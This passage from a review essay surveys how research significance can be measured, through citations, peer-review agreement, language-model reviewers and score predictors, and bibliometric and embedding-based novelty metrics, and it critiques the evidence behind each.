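Neither method can show whether one field matters more than another. Dividing by the average gives every field a mean score of 1, so a field devoted to a trivial problem scores the same on average as one devoted to a deadly disease. Someone choosing between projects in different fields needs another reason to prefer one.

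Normalisation also leaves popular topics with an advantage within their field. Hargens and Felmlee observed in 1984 that older work collects more citations in a growing field than in a stable one, because more new authors cite it. A growing topic within a field probably benefits in the same way.

Researchers can also raise their total citation counts by publishing a great deal. *A Measure of Research Taste* (Koltun and Hafner, 2021) proposes a score that balances the impact of a researcher's papers against their number. Researchers score higher by concentrating on papers that others will use, so the score comes closer to measuring research taste than a total does. But it is still based on citations, so prestige and fashion affect it too.

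Normalising by year also doesn't help papers whose citations come late. Ke and colleagues (2015) measure such delays in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*. They draw a straight line from a paper's citation count in its year of publication to the count in its most-cited year. For each year in between, they take the gap between the line and the actual count, divide it by that count (or by 1 if the count is zero), and add up the results. A paper whose yearly citations rise by 2 every year scores 0. One with no citations for ten years and then 20 in the next scores 2 × (0 + 1 + … + 9) = 90. Among 22 million papers, they found a continuous range of scores, with no clear boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. One of their leading examples is the 1935 paper by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen on what physicists now call entanglement.

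Novel work may be especially likely to wait for recognition. Hume relied on time to correct for passing fashion, noting that Homer, who pleased Athens and Rome two thousand years earlier, was still admired in Paris and London. Tong and colleagues' test on papers from 2025 allows at most nineteen months for recognition.

### Citations to results that fail to replicate

Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, examined 80 papers from three projects that repeated published experiments in psychology, economics and the journals Nature and Science. They counted a replication as successful if it found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated, or about 16 more a year. If citations were careful judgments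 of whether results hold up, one would expect researchers to cite a result less once others had failed to reproduce it.

The gap did not close after the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy found that only 12% of later citations of the failed papers acknowledged the failure. Experts had bet on the outcomes before the replications, and their bets predicted well which papers would fail. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy therefore suggest that reviewers accept less reliable results when a paper is more interesting, though they say their data can't establish the cause.

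The size of the gap is uncertain, since the standard error of the yearly figure implies a range of roughly 5 to 27 citations. The estimated difference was largest for Nature and Science, where only eight papers failed to replicate, so a few famous papers can shift the average. *Do Negative Replications Affect Citations?* (Coupé and Reed, 2022) reports that Yang and colleagues (2020) and Schafmeister (2021) found no citation difference in the psychology replications.

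A post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog with the same title as the paper, *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2024), raises a different objection, that one replication study is not enough to call a paper replicable or nonreplicable. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) supports this. It retested claims from 164 papers and applied thirteen definitions of success. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% depending on the definition, and was 49.3% by statistical significance, the standard Serra-Garcia and Gneezy used.

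There is more agreement that papers lose few citations after failing to replicate than that they had more citations to begin with. Coupé and Reed started with 204 replicated economics studies and compared those they could match with other papers that had nearly the same citations in each year before the replication appeared. Studies whose replications refuted them did not lose citations as a result. Because the papers were matched on earlier citations, this design can't show whether weak results attract more citations in the first place. *Is Economics Self-Correcting?*, by Ankel-Peters, Fiala and Neubauer, likewise found that critical comments in the American Economic Review had no effect on citations of the original papers, even when the comments identified substantive problems.

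Retraction has a much larger effect, but journals retract very few papers. Furman and colleagues (2012) estimated that retracted biomedical papers get 65% fewer citations per year after retraction than similar papers.

*Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators* (Dougherty and Horne, 2022) used a much larger set of 45,144 articles from the behavioural and brain sciences, and 190 replication attempts. It found that citations weakly and inconsistently predict accurate statistical reporting, strength of evidence and replicability. This fits the mixed results better than a general rule that false findings get more citations.

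A paper whose findings fail to replicate can still draw attention to an important question, and some of its citations will come from people trying to find the right answer. But a title and abstract give a citation judge little basis for checking the paper's claim. If authors cite surprising claims more, whether or not they hold up, the judge will learn to favor them too.

### Agreement with expert panels

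Expert panels come closer to Hume's qualified judges, because someone selects their members. The panels of the Research Excellence Framework (REF), which assesses research at UK universities, give each output a single grade for originality, significance and rigour. Funders have asked whether citations could replace this expensive exercise. James Wilsdon and colleagues examined the question in *The Metric Tide* (2015), partly by correlating the 2014 grades with citation and other indicators. They concluded that these indicators could support expert review but not replace it.

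*In Which Fields Do Citations Indicate Research Quality?* (Thelwall et al., 2023) compared provisional grades from the next REF with normalised citations for 87,739 articles. The correlations were positive in all 34 subject areas but ranged from about 0.1 to 0.5. No field had a citation level above which every article was excellent. These results are more favourable to citations than Aksnes and colleagues' review suggested, but a single grade can't show whether citations track significance or one of the other criteria.

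These correlations limit how well even a perfect citation predictor could match the panels. If grades and citations were both normally distributed, a correlation of 0.5 would mean that the more cited of two randomly chosen papers had the higher grade about 67% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be 53%. Agreement would be higher for pairs with a wide citation gap.

According to Traag, other studies report far higher agreement, with correlations of up to 0.97. Much of the difference comes from whether the studies compare papers, departments or whole universities. Suppose a paper's grade and its citations both equal its department's strength plus separate random noise, and department strength accounts for 30% of the variation in each. The correlation is then 0.3 for single papers, 0.81 for averages over 10 papers from each department and 0.96 for averages over 50. But within a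 department, citations would not help predict which paper the panel preferred. Using totals instead of averages can raise the correlation further, because large departments have more citations and more highly graded papers.

Experts disagree with one another, so citations should not have to match their grades perfectly. In the Italian research assessment, citation-based indicators agreed with a reviewer about as well as a second reviewer did. A low correlation between citations and grades may therefore reflect noise in the grades as well as in the citations.

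The journal a paper appears in explains much of whatever agreement there is between citation counts and panel grades. Adams, Gurney and Jackson (2008) compared grades from the REF's predecessor with each paper's citations relative to its journal's average, and found essentially no correlation. The panels may have used the journal's name as a guide. Or editors may already have sorted papers by the qualities that both panels and citing researchers notice, leaving only small differences in quality within each journal.

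## How far do peer reviewers agree, and can models reproduce their verdicts?

Conferences and journals ask reviewers directly what they think of a paper, so a review score is a clearer judgement than a citation. But the score also depends on who reviewed the paper, which a model can't work out from the text. The less reviewers agree, the less accurately any model can predict their scores.

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured agreement by sending a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. The committees reached opposite decisions on 25.9% of these papers in 2014 and 23.0% in 2021, according to *The Review Lottery* (2026). Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, the programme chairs who ran the second experiment, concluded in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) that about half of the list of accepted papers would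 change if the conference repeated its reviews.

Disagreement on 23% of papers can change half the list of accepted papers because committees reject most papers. If two committees each accept 23 papers out of 100 and disagree on 23, each has accepted 11 or 12 that the other rejected, half its list. Committees that accepted 23 papers at random would disagree on about 35, so these committees agreed more often than chance, with a kappa of about 0.35.

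Individual reviewers agree less than committees do. Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010), in *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, pooled 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts and found an average kappa of 0.17. In studies that treated verdicts as numbers, the average reliability was 0.34, which means that roughly a third of the variation in scores came from differences between manuscripts that reviewers agreed on, and the rest came from the reviewers.

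*Substantial Agreement of Referee Recommendations at a General Medical Journal*, a study of the German journal Deutsches Ärzteblatt International, argues that kappa makes reviewers look less consistent than they are. Kappa can be low simply because one verdict is very common. If two reviewers each advise against rejection for 90% of papers, they will agree on 82% by chance. If they agree on 85%, kappa is only 0.17. An editor might reasonably be happy with 85% agreement, but kappa is more relevant for training a model, because two reviewers who approve almost everything provide little information about which papers are better.

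Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the 2014 experiment, returned to it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) and attributed about half of the variation in scores to reviewers' subjective preferences. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues examined 134,991 reviews of grant applications at four Norwegian funders. They tested whether disagreement varied with reviewers' similarity, experience and expertise, among other factors. Most of the effects they found were small, so choosing reviewers differently may not reduce disagreement much.

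Most models that predict review scores learn from ICLR scores, which are probably about as noisy as those of NeurIPS. *The Review Lottery* simulates two committees to estimate how much they would disagree. With three reviewers on each committee, the simulated disagreement for 2021 matched the figure from the NeurIPS experiment.

### The ceiling on prediction

Averaging several reviews makes a score more reliable, because the reviewers' individual deviations partly cancel out. If one reviewer's reliability is *R*, the average of *k* reviewers has a reliability of

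Rₖ = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R).

With R = 0.34, the average of three reviewers has a reliability of 1.02/1.68, or about 0.61. The best possible model would predict exactly how reviewers in general regard each paper, but not how the three who reviewed it deviate from that general view. Its correlation with their average would be the square root of 0.61, or about 0.78.

We can use the same assumptions to estimate how well people would do at this task. The last column gives the corresponding pairwise accuracy over all pairs of papers, assuming scores and predictions are normally distributed.

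| Predictor of three reviewers' average score | Correlation | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One other reviewer | 0.45 | 65% |
| The average of three other reviewers | 0.61 | 71% |
| The best possible model | 0.78 | 78% |

A model with a correlation of 0.5 would therefore predict the average better than another reviewer could. The exact ceiling depends on the venue, since Bornmann and colleagues' figure is an average over many journals. Leaving out difficult papers can also raise a test's figures, as it did in Tong and colleagues' ICLR test.

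Agreement among reviewers limits how accurately a model can predict their scores, without limiting how well it can judge significance. If reviewers share a preference for fashionable topics, they agree more and a model can predict their scores more accurately, but the scores are no better as a guide to which research matters.

### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence also looked up the citations of the 2014 NeurIPS submissions seven years later. Among accepted papers, they found no correlation between review scores and citations. Among the 680 rejected papers they traced to a later release elsewhere, those with higher scores got more citations. They concluded that the reviewers had been good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

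The accepted papers all had fairly high scores, and this narrow range lowers any correlation. But anyone choosing among good proposals faces the same narrow range. At the German medical journal, reviewers' recommendations were not associated with citations either.

Authors may know more about their papers' prospects than reviewers do. In *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, Su and colleagues (2025) had 1,342 researchers rank their own submissions to the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), 2,592 papers in all. Over more than a year, authors' highest-ranked papers received twice as many citations as their lowest-ranked ones, and the rankings predicted citations better than the review scores did.

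One explanation is that authors know things that aren't in the paper, such as how easily the method worked. Another is that they promote their favourite papers more. Su and colleagues found that the result held after they accounted for self-citations and for when authors posted preprints, but promotion through talks and personal recommendations is harder to measure. The rankings also don't show how papers by different authors compare, since each author ranks only their own.

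### Asking a language model for a score

The simplest way to predict a review score is to give a language model the paper and ask it to write a peer review that ends in a rating. Developers can also fine-tune the model on past reviews, so that it learns how reviewers write and which ratings they give.

Akella, Siravuri and Rohatgi (2025), in *Pre-review to Peer review*, tried the first method with nine freely downloadable models on papers with public reviews. The models gave average ratings between 7.56 and 8.98 out of 10, while the median human ratings mostly lay between 3 and 7. Akella and colleagues put the inflation at 3 to 5 points. The models were typically off by 1 point or less on papers that people had rated 7 or higher and by about 4.5 to 6.2 points on papers rated 3 or lower, much the same pattern as if a program had given every paper an 8.

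The models were also poor at ranking the papers. When given only the title, keywords and abstract of 26,391 papers, the best model's rank correlation with human scores was 0.153, and Llama-3.3-70B's was 0.001. Another reviewer would be expected to reach about 0.45, but after reading the whole paper. Access to the full text didn't reliably help the models. It reduced the average error of Qwen3-32B from 2.73 to 2.48 points but increased that of Llama-3.3-70B from 2.84 to 3.38.

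Some models' ratings matched citations slightly better than they matched reviewers. On a smaller set of papers, the ratings of gpt-oss-120b had a correlation of 0.21 with citations after five years, compared with 0.14 for the human scores. Akella and colleagues suggest that models may respond to signs of later success in the text, such as clear writing or a popular topic. But both correlations are weak, and leakage could also explain the result, since any paper with a five-year citation count had been out for years before OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

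Better instructions can reduce the inflation. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, gave three models 1,500 submissions to ICLR 2024, with or without conferences' official reviewer guidelines. The table gives the root-mean-square error against the average human rating, so lower is better. ARR is ACL Rolling Review, which reviews papers for language-processing conferences.

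| Model | No guidelines | ARR | ICLR | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 3.06 | 3.18 | 2.91 | 2.07 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 3.86 | 3.27 | 2.91 | 2.72 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.58 | 3.32 | 2.89 | 2.51 |

The guidelines helped in all but one case. Oddly, the NeurIPS guidelines worked better than ICLR's own on papers submitted to ICLR. The advantage also disappeared when Li and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the NeurIPS guidelines as short instructions, which raised Qwen3-30B's error from 2.07 to 3.08. If the NeurIPS criteria had helped the model identify good papers, more of the benefit would probably have remained after the rewording. The original text may simply have made the model give lower scores.

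Measuring error in points can't distinguish between these explanations. A model that rates every paper 3 points too high can remove most of its error by subtracting 3, without getting better at telling which papers reviewers prefer. If the average human ratings have a standard deviation of 1.5, a program that gives every paper the overall average has an error of 1.5, which is lower than any in the table. Li and colleagues don't report whether the guidelines improved the ranking of papers. Akella and colleagues cut gpt-oss-120b's average error from 1.88 to 1.13 points with stricter scoring instructions and more reasoning, but say that this did not improve its alignment with human judgements.

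Li and colleagues also tried to extract reviewers' standards from the reviews themselves. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 reviews at a time and had it write checklists of what reviewers praise and criticise. The checklists helped one model considerably and the others little or not at all, and those from low-quality reviews often worked as well as those from high-quality ones. Adding a point for each virtue on the checklist and subtracting one for each fault raised Qwen3-30B's error from 3.22 to 4.42. Reviewers probably don't weigh every virtue and fault equally, since a single fatal flaw can outweigh several strengths.

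### Training a reviewer on citations

If reviewers often miss papers that later succeed, a developer might train a model to write reviews but reward it for predicting citations. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, did this with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. They first fine-tuned it on human reviews. They then used RL on accepted papers, with a reward that depends on the model's rating *r* and the paper's citation count *c*:

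reward = 10 − 1.8 × |r − min(10, c/5)|, plus 4 if c > 150 and r ≥ 7.

The formula converts 20 citations into a target rating of 4, and 50 or more into a target of 10. For a paper with 200 citations, a rating of 6 earns 2.8, while a rating of 7 earns 8.6 because it also gets the bonus. The formula therefore strongly favors a rating of 7 or more for any paper that might become highly cited.

The main test used papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published. Rasool and colleagues report that, on the 1,000 most cited of these, rank correlations with citations were 0.776 for ReviewGuard and 0.492 for the original human ratings. On the most cited accepted papers, the correlations were 0.427 and 0.18.

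The correlation of 0.776 is hard to trust. The same model reached only 0.461 on the validation set, which Rasool and colleagues used to choose settings. The human correlation also fits poorly with the reviewers' ratings. Reviewers gave an average of 5.32 to the most cited tenth of these papers, which averaged 214 citations, and 5.06 to the least cited tenth, which averaged 5.8 citations. A rank correlation near 0.5 would normally produce a much larger gap. DeepSeek-R1, which Rasool and colleagues did not train on citations, scored 0.748, so training on citations may have contributed little.

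Rasool and colleagues also report that ReviewGuard "rescues" more of the papers that reviewers underrated. Among rejected papers that were later published and had at least 120 citations, it rated 10.2% at 7 or more, compared with 1.8% for human reviewers. But papers that reviewers rate that highly are rarely rejected, so human reviewers could hardly do well on this test. ReviewGuard also rated the 1,000 papers almost a point higher on average, and higher ratings overall will put more papers of every kind above a fixed threshold. To show that the model has better judgement, one would also need to know how many rarely cited papers it rated 7 or more.

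One of the rescued papers introduced MMBench, a test for models that handle images and text. Reviewers for ICLR 2024 gave the paper 5.25, ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, and it later received 1,618 citations. But MMBench was already in wide use when Qwen2 came out in June 2024, so ReviewGuard's score may be another case of leakage.

### Learning from journal tiers

Gong and colleagues trained models to predict a journal's tier from a short research pitch, using editors' decisions rather than reviews. Each test had equal numbers of pitches from the four tiers, so random guessing would score 25%. The best fine-tuned model for each field scored between 55.0% in public administration and 85.5% in psychology. Without this training, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 34.3% across the eight fields and GPT-5.5 averaged 30.9%.

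In management, Gong and colleagues also had people sort the same 120 pitches into tiers. Each of the 48 editors and editorial board members rated eight pitches. The majority votes exclude tied pitches, of which the experts had 31.

| Who judged the management pitches | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Eleven general-purpose language models, average | 31.1% |
| Junior researchers, individually | 31.7% |
| Experts, individually | 36.2% |
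| Junior researchers, majority vote | 40.8% |
| Experts, majority vote | 41.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned on journal tiers | 59.2% |

The small fine-tuned model clearly predicts tiers better than the experts. But it had seen 4,479 labelled pitches in the same format, while the experts had to guess where someone else had drawn the boundaries. The experts' kappa was only 0.047, but their agreement was 0.307 on a measure that gives partial credit for choosing a neighbouring tier, so they agreed more about which pitches were better than about which tier each belonged in.

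A second test suggests that the tier boundaries were also the main difficulty for the models before fine-tuning. Gong and colleagues showed models two pitches and asked which was better. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 agreed with the journal tiers on 76.0% of 300 pairs, although it had scored about as well as chance when asked to name the tier. Fine-tuning raised its agreement on pairs to 84.3%. Much of what it learned from fine-tuning was therefore probably where the boundaries lie. Gong and colleagues didn't report a pairwise score for the human experts.

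It is less clear what the models learned about the pitches, and they may have relied on surface cues. Gong and colleagues argue against this because untrained models would then do well too. But an untrained model may not know which cues go with which tier, and fine-tuning on thousands of examples is a good way to learn them. For instance, their sociology set includes some tourism and hospitality journals, so a model could gain accuracy by placing tourism research in those journals' tier without judging any idea. The pitches also reveal more than the question and theory. Gong and colleagues say they removed the methods, but one of their sample pitches mentions a three-wave survey of employees and their partners, and a model could learn which study designs leading journals favour.

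Most of what the models learned from management did not carry over to the other seven fields, where they averaged between 32.4% and 37.9%. This could be because fields judge significance differently, or because the models learned which topics and methods management journals publish. A model trained on management articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the recent articles, compared with 58.3% for one trained on recent data. The model trained on older articles labelled too many pitches exceptional, which Gong and colleagues attribute to rising standards.

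The fine-tuned models were more accurate when their confidence was higher, averaging 94.6% across the eight fields on the tenth of pitches where it was highest. An editor could use such predictions to sort the clearest cases, though accuracy here measures agreement with the existing hierarchy of journals. Gong and colleagues warn that the models may inherit that hierarchy's bias towards incremental work and dominant paradigms.

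Gong and colleagues also tried RL, rewarding a model when its reasoning led to the correct tier. It scored 40.3% in management, well below direct fine-tuning. They think taste is hard to put into words, so a model learns it better from examples than by being trained to reason about it. But Tong and colleagues got large gains from RL with reasoning when predicting citations, so the result may depend on the label or on how each group set up the training.

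### Predicting REF grades

The REF's grades cover all fields, so they are useful for testing models outside machine learning. In *Can ChatGPT evaluate research quality?* (2024), Mike Thelwall gave ChatGPT-4 the REF's grading criteria and 51 of his own articles, then compared its grades with his. Grades from a single round had an average correlation of 0.281 with his, and averaging the grades from 15 rounds raised the correlation to 0.509.

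Averaging ChatGPT's grades helps for the same reason as averaging human reviewers' grades. The size of the improvement implies that two rounds of ChatGPT's grades correlated at only about 0.25, so they agreed less than two typical reviewers do. When Thelwall removed his weakest articles, the correlation between ChatGPT's average grades and his own fell to 0.200 and was no longer statistically significant. He noted that ChatGPT's grades might reflect each paper's claims about its own originality, significance and rigour.

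He later found that averaged grades based on titles and abstracts alone did better than grades based on full texts, with a correlation of 0.67 on the same 51 articles. This is easier to explain if the model relied on how authors summarise their own contribution than if it assessed rigour, since an abstract rarely contains enough detail to check a method.

Thelwall and Yaghi (2024) sampled up to 200 articles from each of the REF's 34 subject areas. The REF doesn't publish grades for individual articles, so they compared ChatGPT's scores with the average grade of the department that submitted each article. The rank correlations ranged from −0.12 in clinical medicine to 0.78 in psychology, psychiatry and neuroscience, with philosophy at 0.08. In *Can Smaller Large Language Models Evaluate Research Quality?* (2025), Thelwall ran a similar test on 104,187 articles with Gemma-3-27b, a model small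 enough to download, and found positive correlations in all 34 areas.

These results cover far more of science than the ICLR studies. But, as with citations, a departmental average can't show whether the model picked the better of two articles from the same department. A model could also do well by recognising the topics and expensive methods common in strong departments, even without seeing the university's name.

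### Significance, soundness or presentation?

An overall rating combines several judgements, so a model that predicts it could have learned any of them. ICLR reviewers also score soundness, presentation and contribution separately, and contribution is the closest of the three to significance. *SoundnessBench* is useful here because Ho and colleagues took its labels from the soundness scores alone.

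Ho and colleagues asked twelve language models to judge whether proposed experiments could properly test their hypotheses. To create the proposals, they started with 35,209 submissions and kept those on which confident reviewers agreed, leaving out papers with middling soundness scores. They then used Gemini 2.5 Pro to turn each paper into a proposal without results. Of the 1,099 proposals, 641 came from papers that reviewers considered sound and 458 from papers they considered unsound.

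On average, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. When Ho and colleagues told them to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 36.2% of the sound proposals and 19.9% of the unsound ones. The stricter prompt didn't make the models better at telling the two groups apart. Their accuracy, averaged over the two groups, was 58.9% with the normal prompt and 58.2% with the strict one, compared with 50% for guessing.

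The average combines models that behaved differently. With the strict prompt, GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal, while Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 62.7% to 69.3% on the same measure. Larger models weren't necessarily more critical. In the Qwen3.5 family, the 2-billion-parameter model caught 31.0% of unsound proposals, while the 35-billion-parameter model caught 19.2%.

The labels might be unfair to the models, because reviewers saw the results and the models didn't. Ho and colleagues therefore had machine learning researchers judge 327 of the proposals without the results. The models still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound. The reported percentages imply that the researchers agreed with the ICLR label on 260 of the 327, and that their accuracy averaged over sound and unsound proposals was about 75%. On the same proposals with the normal prompt, the best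 model scored 68.8% and the average model 59.1%. So most of the models missed some of the information about soundness that a proposal contains, although one expert per proposal is too few to establish how well people can judge soundness.

The models did detect obvious faults. Ho and colleagues altered 100 sound proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis, and GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The model was much less sensitive to subtler flaws. Training these general-purpose models on soundness scores might improve them, but without it, their approval of a proposal is weak evidence that the method would work.

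None of this shows whether a model that predicts overall ratings has learned significance. Researchers could test this by checking whether the model can predict which of two papers has the higher contribution score when their soundness and presentation scores are equal. The studies described here don't report such a test. Even a good result might not show that the model has learned significance, since reviewers may give a paper a higher contribution score simply because they like it overall.

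Some reviewers now use language models to help write their reviews. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed 188,198 reviews from ICLR and NeurIPS and used a statistical method to identify those that a language model had probably helped to write. These reviews spent more of their text summarising the paper and less on its originality than other reviews did. The paper also cites an estimate by Latona and colleagues that reviewers had such help with at least 15.8% of reviews for ICLR 2024, and that these reviews tended to give higher scores. A model that learns from recent reviews will therefore learn partly from the habits of earlier models, including the tendency to give higher scores.

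## Can a machine measure how novel a piece of research is?

Novelty looks like the easiest quality in a reviewer's overall score to measure separately, because it depends on a comparison with earlier work, most of which a program can search in databases. Researchers have built three main kinds of measure, based on which journals a paper cites together, what later authors cite alongside the paper, or how much its text differs from earlier texts.

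### Unusual combinations of cited journals

New ideas often combine existing ones, so a paper that draws on sources nobody usually connects may be novel. Uzzi, Mukherjee and colleagues (2013), in *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, applied this idea to the reference lists of 17.9 million papers. They took every pair of references in a paper and noted which two journals the pair came from. They then counted how often each pair of journals occurred across all papers from that year. To find out how often it would occur by chance, they repeatedly shuffled the citations between papers, keeping the number of citations to and from each paper the same. Each pair of journals then gets a score,

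z = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts.

If a pair occurs 50 times, and the shuffled counts average 80 with a standard deviation of 10, its score is −3, so the pair is unusual. In 1980, the chemistry journal Tetrahedron scored 21.55 with Experientia and −17.67 with Life Sciences.

A paper with 30 references has 435 pairs, so Uzzi and colleagues summarised each paper with two numbers. The median score shows how conventional its typical pair is, and the 10th percentile shows whether it also has some unusual ones. Of the papers with both a highly conventional median and some unusual pairs, 9.11% were among the 5% most cited after eight years. The rate was 5.82% for papers with only the conventional median, 5.33% for those with only the unusual pairs, and 2.05% for those with neither.

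Bornmann, Tekles and colleagues (2019), in *Do we measure novelty when we analyze unusual combinations of cited references?*, describe a simpler version by Lee, Walsh and Wang that needs no shuffling. It calculates how common a pair of journals is as

commonness = (pairs joining journals A and B × all pairs) / (pairs including A × pairs including B).

Suppose a year's papers contain a million pairs of references, of which 2,000 include journal A and 5,000 include journal B. We would expect the two journals to be paired about 10 times by chance. If they are paired only twice, their commonness is 2/10, or 0.2. A paper's novelty is the negative natural logarithm of the 10th-percentile commonness among its journal pairs. If that percentile is 0.2, the paper's novelty is 1.61.

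Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (*Bias against novelty in science*, 2016; published in Research Policy in 2017) count only pairs of journals that no earlier paper had cited together. Each new pair counts for more if the two journals are rarely cited alongside the same other journals. Only 11% of papers had any new pairs.

All these scores assume that a paper's references show where its idea came from. Tahamtan and Bornmann interviewed researchers who had written landmark papers in bibliometrics, the statistical study of publications, and found that the ideas came from practical problems and conversations with colleagues. The references mainly placed the ideas in context.

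### The disruption index

The disruption index uses citations that arrive after publication. If a paper replaces the work it builds on, later authors should cite it without citing that older work. Let nᵢ be the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, nⱼ the number that cite both, and nₖ the number that cite only its references. The index is

D = (nᵢ − nⱼ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ),

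which runs from −1 to 1. If 60 later papers cite only the focal paper, 20 cite it and its references, and 20 cite only its references, the index is (60 − 20)/100, or 0.4. But suppose the paper also cites a very popular method, so that 1,920 later papers cite only its references. The index then falls to 40/2,000, or 0.02, although authors treat the paper itself in exactly the same way.

Park, Leahey and Funk used the index in a 2023 *Nature* article to argue that science has become much less disruptive since 1945. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, attribute this decline to faulty records. If a database lists no references for a paper, nⱼ and nₖ are both zero, and a single citation gives the paper the maximum score of 1. Such records have become rarer as databases have improved, which lowers the average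 score even if science stays the same.

Holst and colleagues found 972,161 papers with a score of 1 in the original data. A bug in plotting software had hidden them from the published histograms. Without these papers, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents. Holst and colleagues also looked up 100 papers that a second database, SciSciNet, listed without references, and 93 did have references.

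Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) reply in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* that the decline remains without these records. When they removed every SciSciNet paper without references, average disruptiveness still fell by 15.53 percentile points between 1945 and 2010. They also argue that SciSciNet exaggerates the problem because it includes obituaries, book reviews and Dr. Seuss books. Of the 100 papers that Holst and colleagues looked up, 48 were also in Web of Science, the database used in the original study, and 45 of those had their references correctly recorded there.

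The two sides may disagree partly because the decline can reasonably be called slight or large, depending on what it is compared with. When Park and colleagues applied Holst and colleagues' regression to the original data, the index fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010. That is a small change on a scale from −1 to 1, but most papers score so close to zero that the same difference would move a median paper to the 93rd percentile.

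The missing references are a problem for judging a single paper, whoever is right about the trend. The index gives the same perfect score to a paper whose references are missing from its record and to Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's paper on entanglement, which really did cite nothing. Park and colleagues offer some evidence that the index tracks something important, since Nobel-winning papers average 0.131, compared with 0.040 for all papers. However, Nobel committees reward importance as well as novelty, and a difference between averages doesn't show how well the index sorts individual papers. The index also needs years of later citations, so nobody can use it to judge a proposal.

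### Distance from earlier texts

An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually measure the similarity of two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The simplest novelty score is 1 minus the new paper's similarity to the most similar earlier paper. Other versions measure how many earlier papers are close to the new one. Because these measures need only text, they can score an idea before anyone has carried it out.

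A single distance can't show whether a paper applies a familiar method to a new problem or a new method to a familiar one. In *Navigating Ideation Space*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained separate embeddings for problems, methods and findings on 259,340 papers about AI. Their program splits an idea into claims, finds the closest earlier match for each and averages the similarities, giving more weight to claims that connect many others. The novelty score is 1 minus this average. If an idea has three equally weighted claims with similarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7, the average is 0.7 and the novelty score is 0.3.

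Liu and Zhai (2026), in *An Axiomatic Benchmark for Evaluation of Scientific Novelty Metrics*, tested novelty measures without using human novelty ratings. They changed the set of earlier papers and checked whether a paper's score moved in the right direction. For example, adding a copy of the paper to the earlier work should lower its score. Two embedding measures passed this test almost every time, even when the copy was a paraphrase. Liu and Zhai then reworded a quarter of a paper's claims and planted each one in a different earlier paper. Scores fell for only 66% of papers with one measure and 53% with the other, because no single earlier paper closely resembled the new one. Both measures would be just as unreliable at detecting a proposal that combines known ideas from several sources.

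### Agreement with experts

To find out whether these scores measure what experts mean by novelty, researchers have to compare them with experts' judgements. *A review on the novelty measurements of academic papers* (2025) notes that the cost of collecting these judgements has limited such tests.

In one of the largest comparisons, Bornmann and colleagues tested the commonness score and Wang, Veugelers and Stephan's score on 23,206 biomedical papers from F1000Prime. Experts on this service recommend papers and attach tags such as "new finding" or "confirmation". The table shows how much the expected number of each tag changes when a score rises by one standard deviation.

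| Tag | Commonness-based score | Score based on new pairs |
|---|---|---|
| New finding | +7.5% | −3.9% |
| Interesting hypothesis | +17.7% | +1.6% |
| Technical advance | +28.8% | −0.1% |
| Novel drug target | +58.8% | −4.1% |
| Confirmation | −13.5% | −0.7% |
| Negative or null results | −19.9% | −4.8% |

The commonness-based score moves in the expected direction for every tag, and Bornmann and colleagues recommend it. The score based on new pairs does poorly: papers that score higher on it are slightly less likely to be tagged "new finding" or "novel drug target". But even the commonness-based score is a weak guide to an individual paper. Its pseudo-R², roughly the share of variation explained, was only 0.33% for "new finding" and 2.84% for "novel drug target". Experts had already chosen every paper in the set as worth recommending, which probably weakened the relationship.

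A text-based measure may do better. *Measuring the Novelty of Biomedical Papers* (2026) reports that its score, based on distances between pieces of knowledge in a paper's text, was positively associated with every novelty tag. Uzzi and colleagues' score did less well in the same test. That result is hard to reconcile with Bornmann and colleagues' more favourable result for a closely related score.

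ICLR seems to offer a more direct test, because in 2022 and 2023 its reviewers scored novelty separately. For both technical and empirical novelty, Liu and Zhai took the 100 highest-rated and 100 lowest-rated papers on which reviewers agreed. Although these extremes should have been easy to separate, all but one of the systems they tried had rank correlations between −0.18 and 0.18 with the reviewers' scores. The exception was RAG-Novelty, in which a language model reads the paper along with similar earlier papers. Its correlations were 0.69 for technical novelty and 0.58 for empirical novelty.

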